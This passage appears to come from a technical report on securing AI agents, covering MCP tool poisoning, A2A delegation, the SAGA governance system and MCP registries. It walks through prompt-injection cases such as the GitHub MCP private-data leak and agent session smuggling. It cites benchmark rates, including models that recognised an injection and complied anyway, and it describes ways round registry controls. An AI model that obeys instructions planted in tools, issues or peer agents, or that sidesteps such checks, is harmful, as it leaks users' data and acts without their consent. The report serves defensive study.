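In the WhatsApp variant, data that came through a sound tool led the agent to misuse that same tool. Seven weeks later, Invariant Labs published a more consequential case in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. In the demonstration, a user had both kinds of repository and had connected Claude Desktop to her GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository with instructions in it.

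The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the attacker's issue, fetched material from the user's private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

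*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, points out that the attack exploits no bug in the server. The agent could reach private data because the server works through the user's own account. The NSA instead attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools". This mistake has practical consequences because it suggests that vetting tools would have prevented the leak, when the tool was GitHub's own.

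The agent had valid permission to read and write all of the user's repositories. A grant for only the public repository would have stopped the leak. The agent would still have read the issue and might have tried to follow it, but GitHub would have refused the request for private content. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but warns that fixed token permissions often restrict useful work. It proposes a more flexible rule, which its own product enforces, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The user can choose a different repository each session, but can't ask the agent to compare two.

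*GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's comment on the case, attributes it to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server supplies all three. The narrower grant removes access to private data, so the agent has nothing secret to publish, even though it can still read what strangers write and post publicly. In April, Willison had already linked prompt injection through MCP tools to the confused deputy problem.

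### Success rates in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of how often tool poisoning works. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases. (Their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497, and they don't explain the difference.) Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool description, which the researchers placed in the model's input beside the server's genuine tools. They then recorded which calls the model requested.

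An attack counted as a success only if the model requested the harmful action through a legitimate tool. Wang and colleagues counted a call to the poisoned tool instead as a failure, even though the description had evidently influenced the model. Such calls made up about 19% of the failures. The test stopped at the request, so it did not measure whether a harmful call would have done any damage.

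Across 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning the lowest, at 5.1%. Models almost never recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. The most effective type of attack succeeded 46.7% of the time. Like the WhatsApp attack, it left the user's intended call in place but altered one of its parameters, such as the recipient of an email.

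Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. They also took attack texts that an older benchmark had written for tool results and put them into tool descriptions, where the success rate fell to almost zero. The texts did not specify when the model should act. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate for one kind of injection and a high rate for another.

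*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports tests of eight models from the same period, with 32 test cases and five runs of each. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of runs that aimed to execute commands and in every run that aimed to inject code. For Qwen3 32B, the rates were 15% for command attacks and 96% for code attacks. In both categories, all eight models also completed the user's own request at least 96% of the time, so the user would usually have seen nothing wrong.

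### Current models

These figures are now outdated because newer models have replaced most of those tested. Shaikh and Montaruli of Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, ran a larger test from 22 to 24 July 2026, described in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, mostly software libraries for building agents, such as LangChain. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a verdict.

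Every agent had access to a legitimate server, with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools. The researchers planted a file containing a secret among the agent's working files and set up a separate web server to record any requests it received. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a tool call that read the planted file, or one that contained the secret or the recording server's address. It also counted if the recording server received a request. The researchers let the tool calls run, unlike Wang and colleagues.

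Attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9%. The recording server received a request in 742 of these, and the request included the secret in 255. These counts are lower than the number of successes partly because of the set-up. In about half of the successes, the agent gave the recording server's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which logged the call but forwarded nothing.

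| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checks tool descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked 14 of the scenarios, though its developers had not intended it as a defence against poisoning.

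The low rates at the top of the table are real progress, but they probably overstate how safe those models are. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques and used the same ones for every model, without tailoring attacks to any of them. They acknowledge that some models' training may have included similar attacks. They also didn't measure how well each agent did its job without an attack, so a low rate can mean that an agent rarely managed to call the right tools at all. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6% in this test and 70.9% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The difference in test design must account for much of that gap, which is a good reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

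Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from complying with it. Claude Sonnet 5 complied only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Newer models were not always more resistant. Anthropic's newer models did better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests that newer models will resist some attacks better than others. It studies a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent, and it counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the malicious tool. Three attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions worked less well on a newer group of models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, than on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average success rates fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%.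 Of the two attacks that exploited the way pages register tools, one fell from 100% to 94% and the other stayed at 100%. Better judgement helps a model handle a suspicious description, but it helps much less when the system presents the attacker's tool exactly as it would a genuine one.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, all of which rejected them. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain's developers said their library was meant to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said it already advises developers in its documentation to connect only servers they trust. Each reply is reasonable, since a library can't easily tell an instruction from an explanation, but together they leave the checking to whoever deploys the agent, who may have assumed that the software did it.

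### Where the 78.3% figure comes from

Press coverage often cites a much higher number. A November VentureBeat article, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured a 78.3% success rate against an agent with five connected servers. The article links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide from the software vendor Cycode. The guide makes the same attribution and seems to be the source of the error.

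The figure comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which cites Unit 42 only on a different subject, a feature called sampling that lets a server ask the host's model to write text. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024, and an attacker already controlled one of the connected servers. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when that server was the only one connected, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

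Maloyan and Namiot don't define precisely what they counted as a success, and nobody should apply the number to current models. The upward trend is more useful. The WhatsApp case suggests that it occurs because each server added to an agent brings permissions that an attacker at any other server can try to use. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, blocking all data flow between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

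### Filters and repeated attempts

One obvious defence is to scan descriptions and data for suspicious text before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to look for commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. Most of the others put the malicious text outside the tool description, worded it as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, usually because they advised the model to use a neighbouring tool, as good documentation does. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* reports another test, in which one of two open-source scanners recognised only 4 of 120 malicious servers.

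Suppose a much better filter stops 95% of attacks. An attacker who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through. If he makes *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 attempts at 5% each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Chance per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
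| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 33% |

The assumption that attempts are independent is questionable. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict both times. If every combination had the same 22.9% chance of success in each run, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time. Whether an attack works evidently depends mostly on the particular text, model and framework, so sending one failed text another nineteen times helps the attacker much less than the formula predicts. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 is also a share of tested combinations, not the chance that any given attempt succeeds.

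But a real attacker would vary the text, which makes the attempts more independent. If he can see which ones fail, he can also improve them, and later attempts may succeed more than 5% of the time. Anyone who can write to the support assistant can send it twenty tickets in an afternoon at no cost, and the company can't easily tell which odd-looking tickets are part of a series.

A filter that catches most attacks therefore helps against careless or untargeted attackers, and it may give the company time to notice a persistent one. But it can't justify giving the agent broad permissions, because the filter would then have to catch every attack. The harm from any attack that gets through depends entirely on what the agent is allowed to do. If the support assistant can read only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, an attacker can't use it to read another customer's record, however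 many times they try.

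## From April 2025: securing messages between agents

Limiting the support assistant to one customer's record protects other customers only while the assistant does all the work itself. If it passes part of a task to another company's agent, a second model reads the data, and that agent has permissions the first company didn't grant and can't inspect. Google designed A2A to standardise such handovers. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* gives the example of a hiring manager who asks her agent to find job candidates, which it does with other agents' help.

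### How one agent hands work to another

Ghumare (2026) explains A2A through four objects in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol. An Agent Card is a document that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an ID, a status and a history. A message carries text, files or structured data between agents. An artifact is whatever a task produces, such as a report.

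Suppose a customer's parcel arrived broken and the support assistant has to file a claim with the courier, which runs its own claims agent. The assistant fetches the claims agent's card from a fixed path on the courier's domain, */.well-known/agent-card.json*. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{"name": "Claims Agent",
 "description": "Handles claims for damaged parcels",
 "version": "1.0.0",
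 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"protocolBinding": "GRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "url": "claims.courier.example:443"}],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "file_claim",
    "name": "File a claim",
    "description": "Opens a claim for a damaged parcel",
    "tags": ["claims", "parcels"]}]}
```

A2A supports three connection formats, including gRPC. The assistant picks the first format on the list that it can use, logs in and sends a message with the order number and a photo. The claims agent can answer directly or open a task and return its ID. While the task runs, the assistant can check its status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address where the claims agent can send them. As in MCP's discovery step, that address may lead into an internal network, so the claims agent should refuse to call private addresses.

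A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The assistant can see the claims agent's card, the task ID and the task's status, but not the claims agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets competitors' agents work together without exposing their internals. But while the assistant's company can control what it sends and to whom, it has very little control over what happens next.

Agents also have only weak evidence for choosing which agent to message. A2A describes skills with names, tags and examples but has no standard vocabulary for them. Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model's judgement or a routing table that the developer writes. A2A also has no standard directory of agents, a gap that later registries try to fill.

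Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into it that August. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026 and is the first that its developers call stable. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. According to the announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Backing a standard takes little effort, though, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

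### Logging in, and what the receiver decides

A2A relies on existing web login methods, such as API keys and OAuth tokens. Under an early version of the A2A Protocol specification (0.2.1), the client reads the card to learn which methods the server accepts, obtains a credential outside A2A, and sends it in an HTTP header with every request. The server must authenticate each request. Red Hat (2025) adds that the card must not contain these credentials, a sensible rule since anyone can download the card.

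A2A lets an agent discover an unfamiliar agent automatically, but it doesn't establish whether either should trust the other. Before the support assistant's first claim, someone at its company therefore has to go outside A2A and either arrange an account with the courier or connect the two companies' login systems.

Once the assistant has logged in, the claims agent decides what the assistant may do, as IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains. Version 1.0 of A2A still leaves these rules to the receiving agent, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7. MCP doesn't set these rules either.

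Version 1.0 is more specific about access to tasks. The claims agent must check that a caller has a right to a task, even if the caller knows its ID. If the caller has no right to it, the reply should be the same as for a task that doesn't exist. Otherwise, an attacker could try many IDs and learn from the replies which ones are real. The new function for listing tasks must also include only those the caller has a right to, because otherwise one customer company could list another's claims.

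### What a signed Agent Card proves

The assistant reads the card before it has any reason to trust the courier's server. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building library, points out that someone who alters the card in transit or substitutes another can redirect the assistant's requests to a different machine, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent lacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists impersonating legitimate agents among A2A's risks. In one form of this attack, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

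A2A therefore lets an operator sign its cards. The courier generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one. Its software converts the card to a canonical form, which fixes the spacing and the order of fields so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with the private key and attaches the signature to the card. The signature covers the name, address, skills and login methods, but not itself. The assistant repeats the formatting and checks the signature with the courier's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address.

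A label beside the signature identifies the key, and another field can give the address to fetch it from. An attacker who replaces the whole card can fill in both fields, sign the card with his own private key and point the assistant to his own public key, so the signature will be valid. The check is useful only if the assistant's company already has a list of the keys, or key addresses, that belong to the courier. The API7 guide leaves it to the operator to provide that list and to decide what to do when a key is revoked.

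The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is more careful, explaining that a signature protects the card's integrity and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

Even a signature from the right courier doesn't show that the claims agent is honest or good at handling claims, because the courier wrote and signed the skills list itself. The courier can replace the model behind the agent without changing the card, and an attacker can take control of the agent while the card stays correct. The assistant's model also reads the card's descriptions and examples, so a malicious operator can put a prompt injection there and sign it, as Invariant Labs put one in a tool's description. Signing the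 card and checking the signature are both optional.

### Whom the second agent sees

A2A messages don't name the user or the calling agent, so when the assistant contacts the claims agent on behalf of an employee, the claims agent identifies its caller from the credential in the HTTP header. The caller it identifies therefore depends on which credential the assistant sends.

| Credential | Whom the claims agent sees | Difficulty |
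|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own token | The assistant | The employee disappears from the record, and the claims agent can't apply limits that depend on her |
| The employee's token, forwarded | The employee | The assistant disappears from the record, and the token was meant for another service |
| A new token that names both | The employee, with the assistant acting for her | Both companies need an authorization server that they accept |

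Permissions should shrink at each step. The employee may be allowed to read all customers' records in her region and approve refunds. For this ticket, the assistant needs to read only one customer's record and doesn't need to approve refunds. The claims agent needs only the order number, the photo and the delivery address. Nobody in the chain can pass on a permission they lack, so *P*(claims agent) ⊆ *P*(assistant) ⊆ *P*(employee), where *P* is the set of things each party may do with the company's data.

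OAuth has a method for this called token exchange, which can express both impersonation and delegation, as Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note. The difference is whether the new token still shows that somebody is acting for the user. Under the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the assistant sends the authorization server the employee's token and proof of its own identity, and requests a token for the claims agent with a narrower scope. If the server's policy allows the assistant to act for her, the content of the new token might be:

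```json
{"sub": "employee-117",
 "aud": "claims.courier.example",
 "scope": "claims:create",
 "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"}}
```

The *sub* field names the employee, whose authority is in use, and *act*, the actor claim, names the program that is using it. If the claims agent then needs help from a repair-estimate agent, it can exchange this token for another. The claims agent becomes the actor and the assistant moves one level down:

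```json
"act": {"sub": "claims-agent",
        "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"}}
```

An investigator can read the chain from the inside out, but under the standard the earlier actors are there only for information. A server deciding on access should consider just the user and the current actor. Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step, because the authorization server decides what scope to grant. Each step requires another request to an authorization server, which is awkward when the next agent belongs to a company that uses a different one.

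A narrow token also limits only what the claims agent can do with the employee's authority. The claims agent has its own access to the courier's systems, perhaps including payouts, that did not come from her. If the assistant passes on a ticket that contains an injected instruction, the claims agent's model may follow it with the courier's permissions, making the claims agent a confused deputy one company further from the ticket's author than the assistant is.

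A2A has a procedure for when an agent finds partway through a task that it lacks a permission. If the claims agent can't proceed without an approval, it sets the task's status to *AUTH_REQUIRED* and explains what it needs. The assistant can refuse, or set its own task to the same status and pass the question up to the employee. Ghumare stresses that credentials should then be sent outside the chain of messages, because otherwise every agent along the way could read them. The status itself grants no permission, and an approval for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

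### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is a proposal for delegation that anyone in the chain can verify. According to *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it combines an agent's identity, its permission limits and the delegation history in a single token tied to a particular invocation. AIP builds on Biscuit, an existing token format that expresses restrictions as rules in Datalog, a small logic language.

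With a Biscuit token, the assistant can make a narrower copy itself, without asking a server. The issuer signs a first block, which might permit reading customer records. The assistant appends a second block with a condition, such as that the customer must be number 4471, and passes the token to the claims agent. The claims agent can add further conditions but can't remove earlier ones, because each block's signature depends on the chain before it. A server that receives the token needs only the issuer's public key to check the signatures, and refuses the request unless it meets every condition.

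This is close to the capabilities that Hardy favoured in 1988, since the token can specify the object as well as the permission. It also narrows permissions automatically, whereas with token exchange the narrowing depends on a server's policy. However, the issuer doesn't see the narrowed copies, so it can't record every handover and refuse the next one, as a central server can with token exchange. Instead, the company has to rely on short lifetimes or distribute lists of revoked tokens to every server that might receive one. A token limited to customer 4471 also still lets a hijacked agent misuse that customer's record.

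### An attack within a permitted conversation

These tokens help decide whether to allow a request, but an authenticated agent can still be hostile. Unit 42 demonstrated this in late 2025 with an attack it named agent session smuggling. A financial assistant sent an ordinary request over A2A to a research agent the researchers controlled. Before giving its final answer, the research agent used the open session to ask further questions and slip in instructions. The financial assistant disclosed its configuration and earlier parts of its conversation with the user. In another run, it bought shares the user hadn't asked for.

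Unit 42's attack used a normal feature of A2A rather than a flaw in it. The protocol lets an agent ask for more information in the middle of a task, which useful agents often need to do. A malicious agent has its own model and can adapt each message to the previous reply, whereas a poisoned tool description is the same text for every user. The user may see only the final answer and none of the exchange that led to it.

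The researchers demonstrated the attack on a system they had built, and the result doesn't tell us how often such attacks would succeed against current models. It does show fairly clearly that checking signatures isn't enough for access control, because the research agent's card would have passed. Requiring the user to approve each purchase outside the conversation between the agents would have helped, as would denying the financial assistant permission to trade while it does research.

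### SAGA: a provider that decides who may talk to whom

SAGA, a research system with published code, lets an agent's owner decide in advance which agents may contact it and how often. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) explains SAGA's design, then ways to attack it. A central service called the provider keeps the records of users and agents and enforces the owners' rules. SAGA would work as follows for the courier's claims agent.

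1. An employee of the courier registers as a user. The provider verifies her identity through an outside login service, so that a real person is answerable for every agent she owns.
2. She registers the claims agent. She supplies its identifier and contact details, which a cryptographic signature ties to her, along with a supply of one-time keys and a contact policy. The policy consists of patterns for the identifiers of permitted callers, each with a budget, which is the number of contacts it allows. The provider starts a counter.
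3. The support assistant asks the provider for the claims agent's details. The provider checks the policy, the counter and whether any one-time keys are left. If all is well, it sends the signed contact details and one key, and increases the counter.
4. The assistant checks the signature on the contact details, so that the provider can't quietly substitute another address.
5. The two agents use the one-time key to agree on a shared secret, and derive from it an access control token for this assistant alone. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
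6. When the token expires, the assistant has to return to the provider for a new key, which uses up more of the budget.

The owner can change the policy, add keys, reset the counter or revoke the agent at any time. If she sets a budget of 10 contacts and each token allows 50 requests, the assistant can send at most 500 requests before she has to renew its access, whereas an API key pasted into a settings file has no such limit.

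The provider takes no part in the conversation after step 3, so it doesn't become a bottleneck. However, revoking an agent there presumably stops only new contacts, and a token that a partner already holds keeps working until it runs out. The owner can shorten that period with shorter-lived tokens, but this means more requests to the provider.

SAGA wouldn't have stopped Unit 42's research agent from sending hidden instructions to the financial assistant, since the assistant had chosen to contact it. SAGA would have limited the number of messages and recorded who owned the research agent. That record is useful after an attack and may deter some people from trying one.

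### If the provider is malicious

The design depends on an honest provider, which holds everyone's policies, contact details and keys. A company running it in a public cloud has to consider insiders as well as outside attackers. Engineers already protect such a service against crashes by running several copies, synchronised through the Raft protocol. A service with 2*f* + 1 copies keeps working if *f* of them fail. But Raft only protects against copies that stop working, not against copies that send false information, which is called a Byzantine fault.

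Laws and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled a minority of the copies, including the one that leads the others. They identified six classes of attack and carried out several of them.

| What the provider does | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Discards or corrupts a registration | The user can't join, perhaps permanently, since each person gets only one identity |
| Skips the identity check | Agents operate with nobody answerable for them |
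| Copies login details and email addresses | The attacker takes over agents, and other accounts where users reused a password |
| Confirms a revocation without carrying it out | A rogue agent stays active while its owner believes it is gone |
| Ignores a contact policy or hands out extra keys | A forbidden agent reaches its target |
| Refuses permitted contacts | Agents that depend on each other stop working |

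The attacks are worse in combination, because an agent that can contact anyone and that nobody can trace can break the rules with little risk of consequences.

The most thorough remedy, SAGA-BFT, makes the copies vote using a method that works even if some of them send false messages. It needs 3*f* + 1 copies instead of 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the number of faulty copies it can tolerate, so tolerating one takes four machines instead of three. The extra communication is a bigger drawback. Under Raft, the number of messages per operation grows in proportion to the number of copies, *n*, while Byzantine voting often needs a number proportional to *n*². In Laws and colleagues' measurements, SAGA-BFT handled the most common requests at roughly 1% of ordinary SAGA's rate. It also doesn't prevent data theft, because a copy can vote correctly and still leak everything it stores.

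SAGA-MON monitors the provider without changing it. The cloud operator records the requests and replies, reads the provider's database directly from the disk and compares the two. Once the provider confirms that a user has revoked an agent, the revocation must appear in the database within a short time. SAGA-MON kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. But the monitor has to read the decrypted traffic, so users who distrust the provider must now trust the cloud operator with the same information.

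SAGA-AUD, which kept about 85%, requires no help from the operator. Users test the provider with requests whose correct answer they know. They try to register with false credentials, revoke an agent and then look it up, and register pairs of agents whose policies forbid or allow contact. If an attacker tampers with a share α of requests, each test detects tampering with probability *q*, and a round consists of *m* tests, then the chance of catching him in a given round is 1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ. Dividing the time between rounds by this chance gives the expected time to detection. Laws and colleagues use four tests every 15 seconds and assume that a test never misses tampering (*q* = 1), for which the formula gives these times:

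| Share of requests tampered with | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 seconds |
| 1% | about 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 63 minutes |

These detection times are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the provider does. This requires that the provider cannot tell testers from ordinary users, and Laws and colleagues give detailed advice on how testers can blend in. A targeted attack is harder to catch, because an attacker who wants to reach only the courier's claims agent can treat every other request correctly without having to recognise the testers. SAGA-MON has a better chance of noticing such an attacker because it compares all requests, not a sample.

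A mixed design, SAGA-HYB, divides the records by risk. Records of agents with powerful permissions go to a part of the provider that uses Byzantine voting, those of medium-risk agents go to a part with monitoring and auditing, and the rest go to the ordinary version. Laws and colleagues report that this design's response times are at best twice SAGA's. Monitoring looks like the reasonable place for most companies to start, since a 5% loss of throughput is far easier to accept than a 99% loss.

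### InterSAGE and credentials for skills

InterSAGE, from August 2026, is a more ambitious design, unrelated to SAGA's provider despite the similar name. Zou and colleagues had earlier built a system that recorded agents' identities and permissions on a blockchain, and found that delays, fees and the need for a shared ledger limited where people could use it. InterSAGE doesn't use a blockchain and is meant to work alongside A2A and MCP.

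Each agent gets an identity card with separate signatures for its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, so an attacker who breaks into the operator's systems couldn't pass off altered code as the developer's. Skills and tools also need signed credentials, which are issued by the skill's distributor or the tool's provider and are valid only for the agent that presents them. This scheme addresses a weakness of A2A's cards, in which operators vouch for themselves. However, a distributor's signature still doesn't show that the agent uses the skill well.

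Permissions can only shrink as they pass from the developer to the operator to the running agent, and the credentials themselves contain the limits. A mistake in a company's access rules therefore can't give an agent more access than its credentials allow. The agent signs a log of its actions with a key that the operating system's kernel protects, so it can't later deny taking them. Anyone who compromises the kernel could presumably forge the log.

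*InterSAGE* reports no measurements of these protections. Zou and colleagues call it a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications. They describe five of its nine security functions in some detail, including identity and delegation, and only outline the other four, which include payment and action logging. The numbers they cite describe existing security problems, such as Cisco's finding that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had vulnerabilities.

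Zou and colleagues also claim that InterSAGE is the only design to combine persistent identity, verified discovery, negotiated permissions and accountability. They base this on a comparison with more than 50 other efforts and concede that earlier work anticipated each part. Their contrast with AIP seems overstated. They object that AIP enforces least privilege by evaluating rules at each call rather than through limits signed into the credential, but the conditions in a Biscuit token are also signed, and no later holder can remove them. Zou and colleagues have yet to publish tests showing whether InterSAGE's approach is safer in practice or fast enough to use.

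## From September 2025: registries of tools and agents

Before the support assistant uses a tool or hands over a claim to another agent, someone has to decide which servers and agents it may connect to. Many companies do this with a registry, a catalogue of MCP servers or agents that lists who published each one and how to reach it. A company can use the registry to control which servers its staff can find and which publishers it accepts, and to record which version of a server someone has checked.

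A registry doesn't block unlisted servers by itself, because an MCP client connects to whatever address or command is in its settings. An employee can bypass the registry, perhaps unknowingly, by copying a server's address from a web page. To keep unlisted servers out, the company needs a client that checks each server against the registry before using it, or a broker that does so on the network.

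Registries also control only which tools and agents are admitted. GitHub's official MCP server would be on most companies' approved lists, but Invariant Labs leaked a user's salary through it in a test.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened its official registry as a preview on 8 September 2025. Work had begun in February, when MCP's creators asked outside developers to help build a central catalogue. The registry stores descriptions of servers but not their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The code stays with a package registry such as npm, where developers publish JavaScript software, or with whoever runs the server.

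Each description follows a format called *server.json*. If the courier from the previous section offered a parcel-tracking server, a shortened entry might look like this:

```json
{"name": "example.courier/parcel-tracking",
 "description": "Tracks parcels by order number",
 "version": "1.0.0",
 "packages": [
   {"registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@courier/parcel-tracking-mcp",
    "version": "1.0.0",
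    "transport": {"type": "stdio"}}]}
```

The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, and a publisher has to prove its right to use it. For a namespace such as *io.github.username*, the publisher logs in to that GitHub account. For *example.courier*, the courier has to show that it controls the domain courier.example by adding a DNS record or answering an HTTP challenge. This stops an attacker from publishing under the courier's name, but an attacker can still buy a similar domain and prove control of that.

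The registry also checks that the publisher owns the package. Otherwise, anyone could list someone else's software as their own. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must contain a field called *mcpName* that matches the name in the registry. Python packages need a matching line in their description, and Docker images need a matching label.

The rule is weaker for MCPB files, ready-made bundles that developers host on GitHub or GitLab. Each file's address must contain the letters "mcp", and the entry must include its SHA-256 hash. The registry doesn't check the hash, but clients do before they install the file.

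According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can edit the description of a published version, so a publisher who wants to change it has to submit a new version. The software may still change, because whoever runs a remote server can replace the code behind its address without changing the registry entry.

The project leaves security scanning to the package registries and the catalogues that copy its data. Its maintainers act mainly on reports. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with known vulnerabilities. The policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers usually remove an entry by setting its status to "deleted", which leaves it readable. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that other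 catalogues copy the data about once an hour and keep each status up to date. A catalogue that doesn't update statuses will keep offering a server after the maintainers have removed it.

In late 2026 the project's documentation still describes the registry as a preview whose data may be reset. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, lists general availability of the first stable interface as an idea without a target date.

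### Private registries and the clients that enforce them

The official registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so the company can't list its customer-database server there. The company can instead run a private registry with the same interface, copying the public entries it approves and adding its own. A client that can read one registry with this interface can read the others. The interface has a *_meta* field for extra information, such as the result of a security scan.

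GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, can enforce a private registry. An administrator enters the registry's address and chooses between two policies (GitHub, *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, 2025). "Allow all", the default, shows the listed servers as recommendations. Under "Registry only", the code editor VS Code blocks any unlisted server when someone tries to run it.

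At its launch in November 2025, this policy checked remote servers by name and address, but local servers by name alone. Users set that name in a settings file on their own computers, so if the list contains a server called *ticket-server*, a user can give that name to any program and VS Code will run it. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now describes the whole check as a comparison of names or IDs that users can bypass by editing a file. GitHub no longer recommends the policy for restricting access, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes it as a preview that isn't a development priority.

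The recommended replacement is an allowlist in a settings file that the company controls. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced it in August 2026. The allowlist can match a remote server by its address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. It can also match servers by name, but GitHub calls this a convenience and not a security control. If the client can't interpret the list, it blocks the server. In recent versions of VS Code, the allowlist overrides the registry, so a server in the registry but not on the allowlist stays blocked.

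The older registry policy can also fail without anyone trying to bypass it. VS Code has to fetch the policy from GitHub, and if the first attempt fails and the editor has no saved copy, the policy restricts nothing, according to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. The Claude and Codex agents that run inside the same editor can't enforce the newer settings, so VS Code turns both agents off by default wherever a company uses managed settings. An administrator can allow them again, but they then run without Copilot's MCP controls.

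Amp, another programming agent, is stricter when it can't reach the registry. It blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*. Amp also blocks many tricks for running something other than the approved package, such as pointing the installer to a different package index. But it compares only the package's name and type, so approval of one version covers all later ones.

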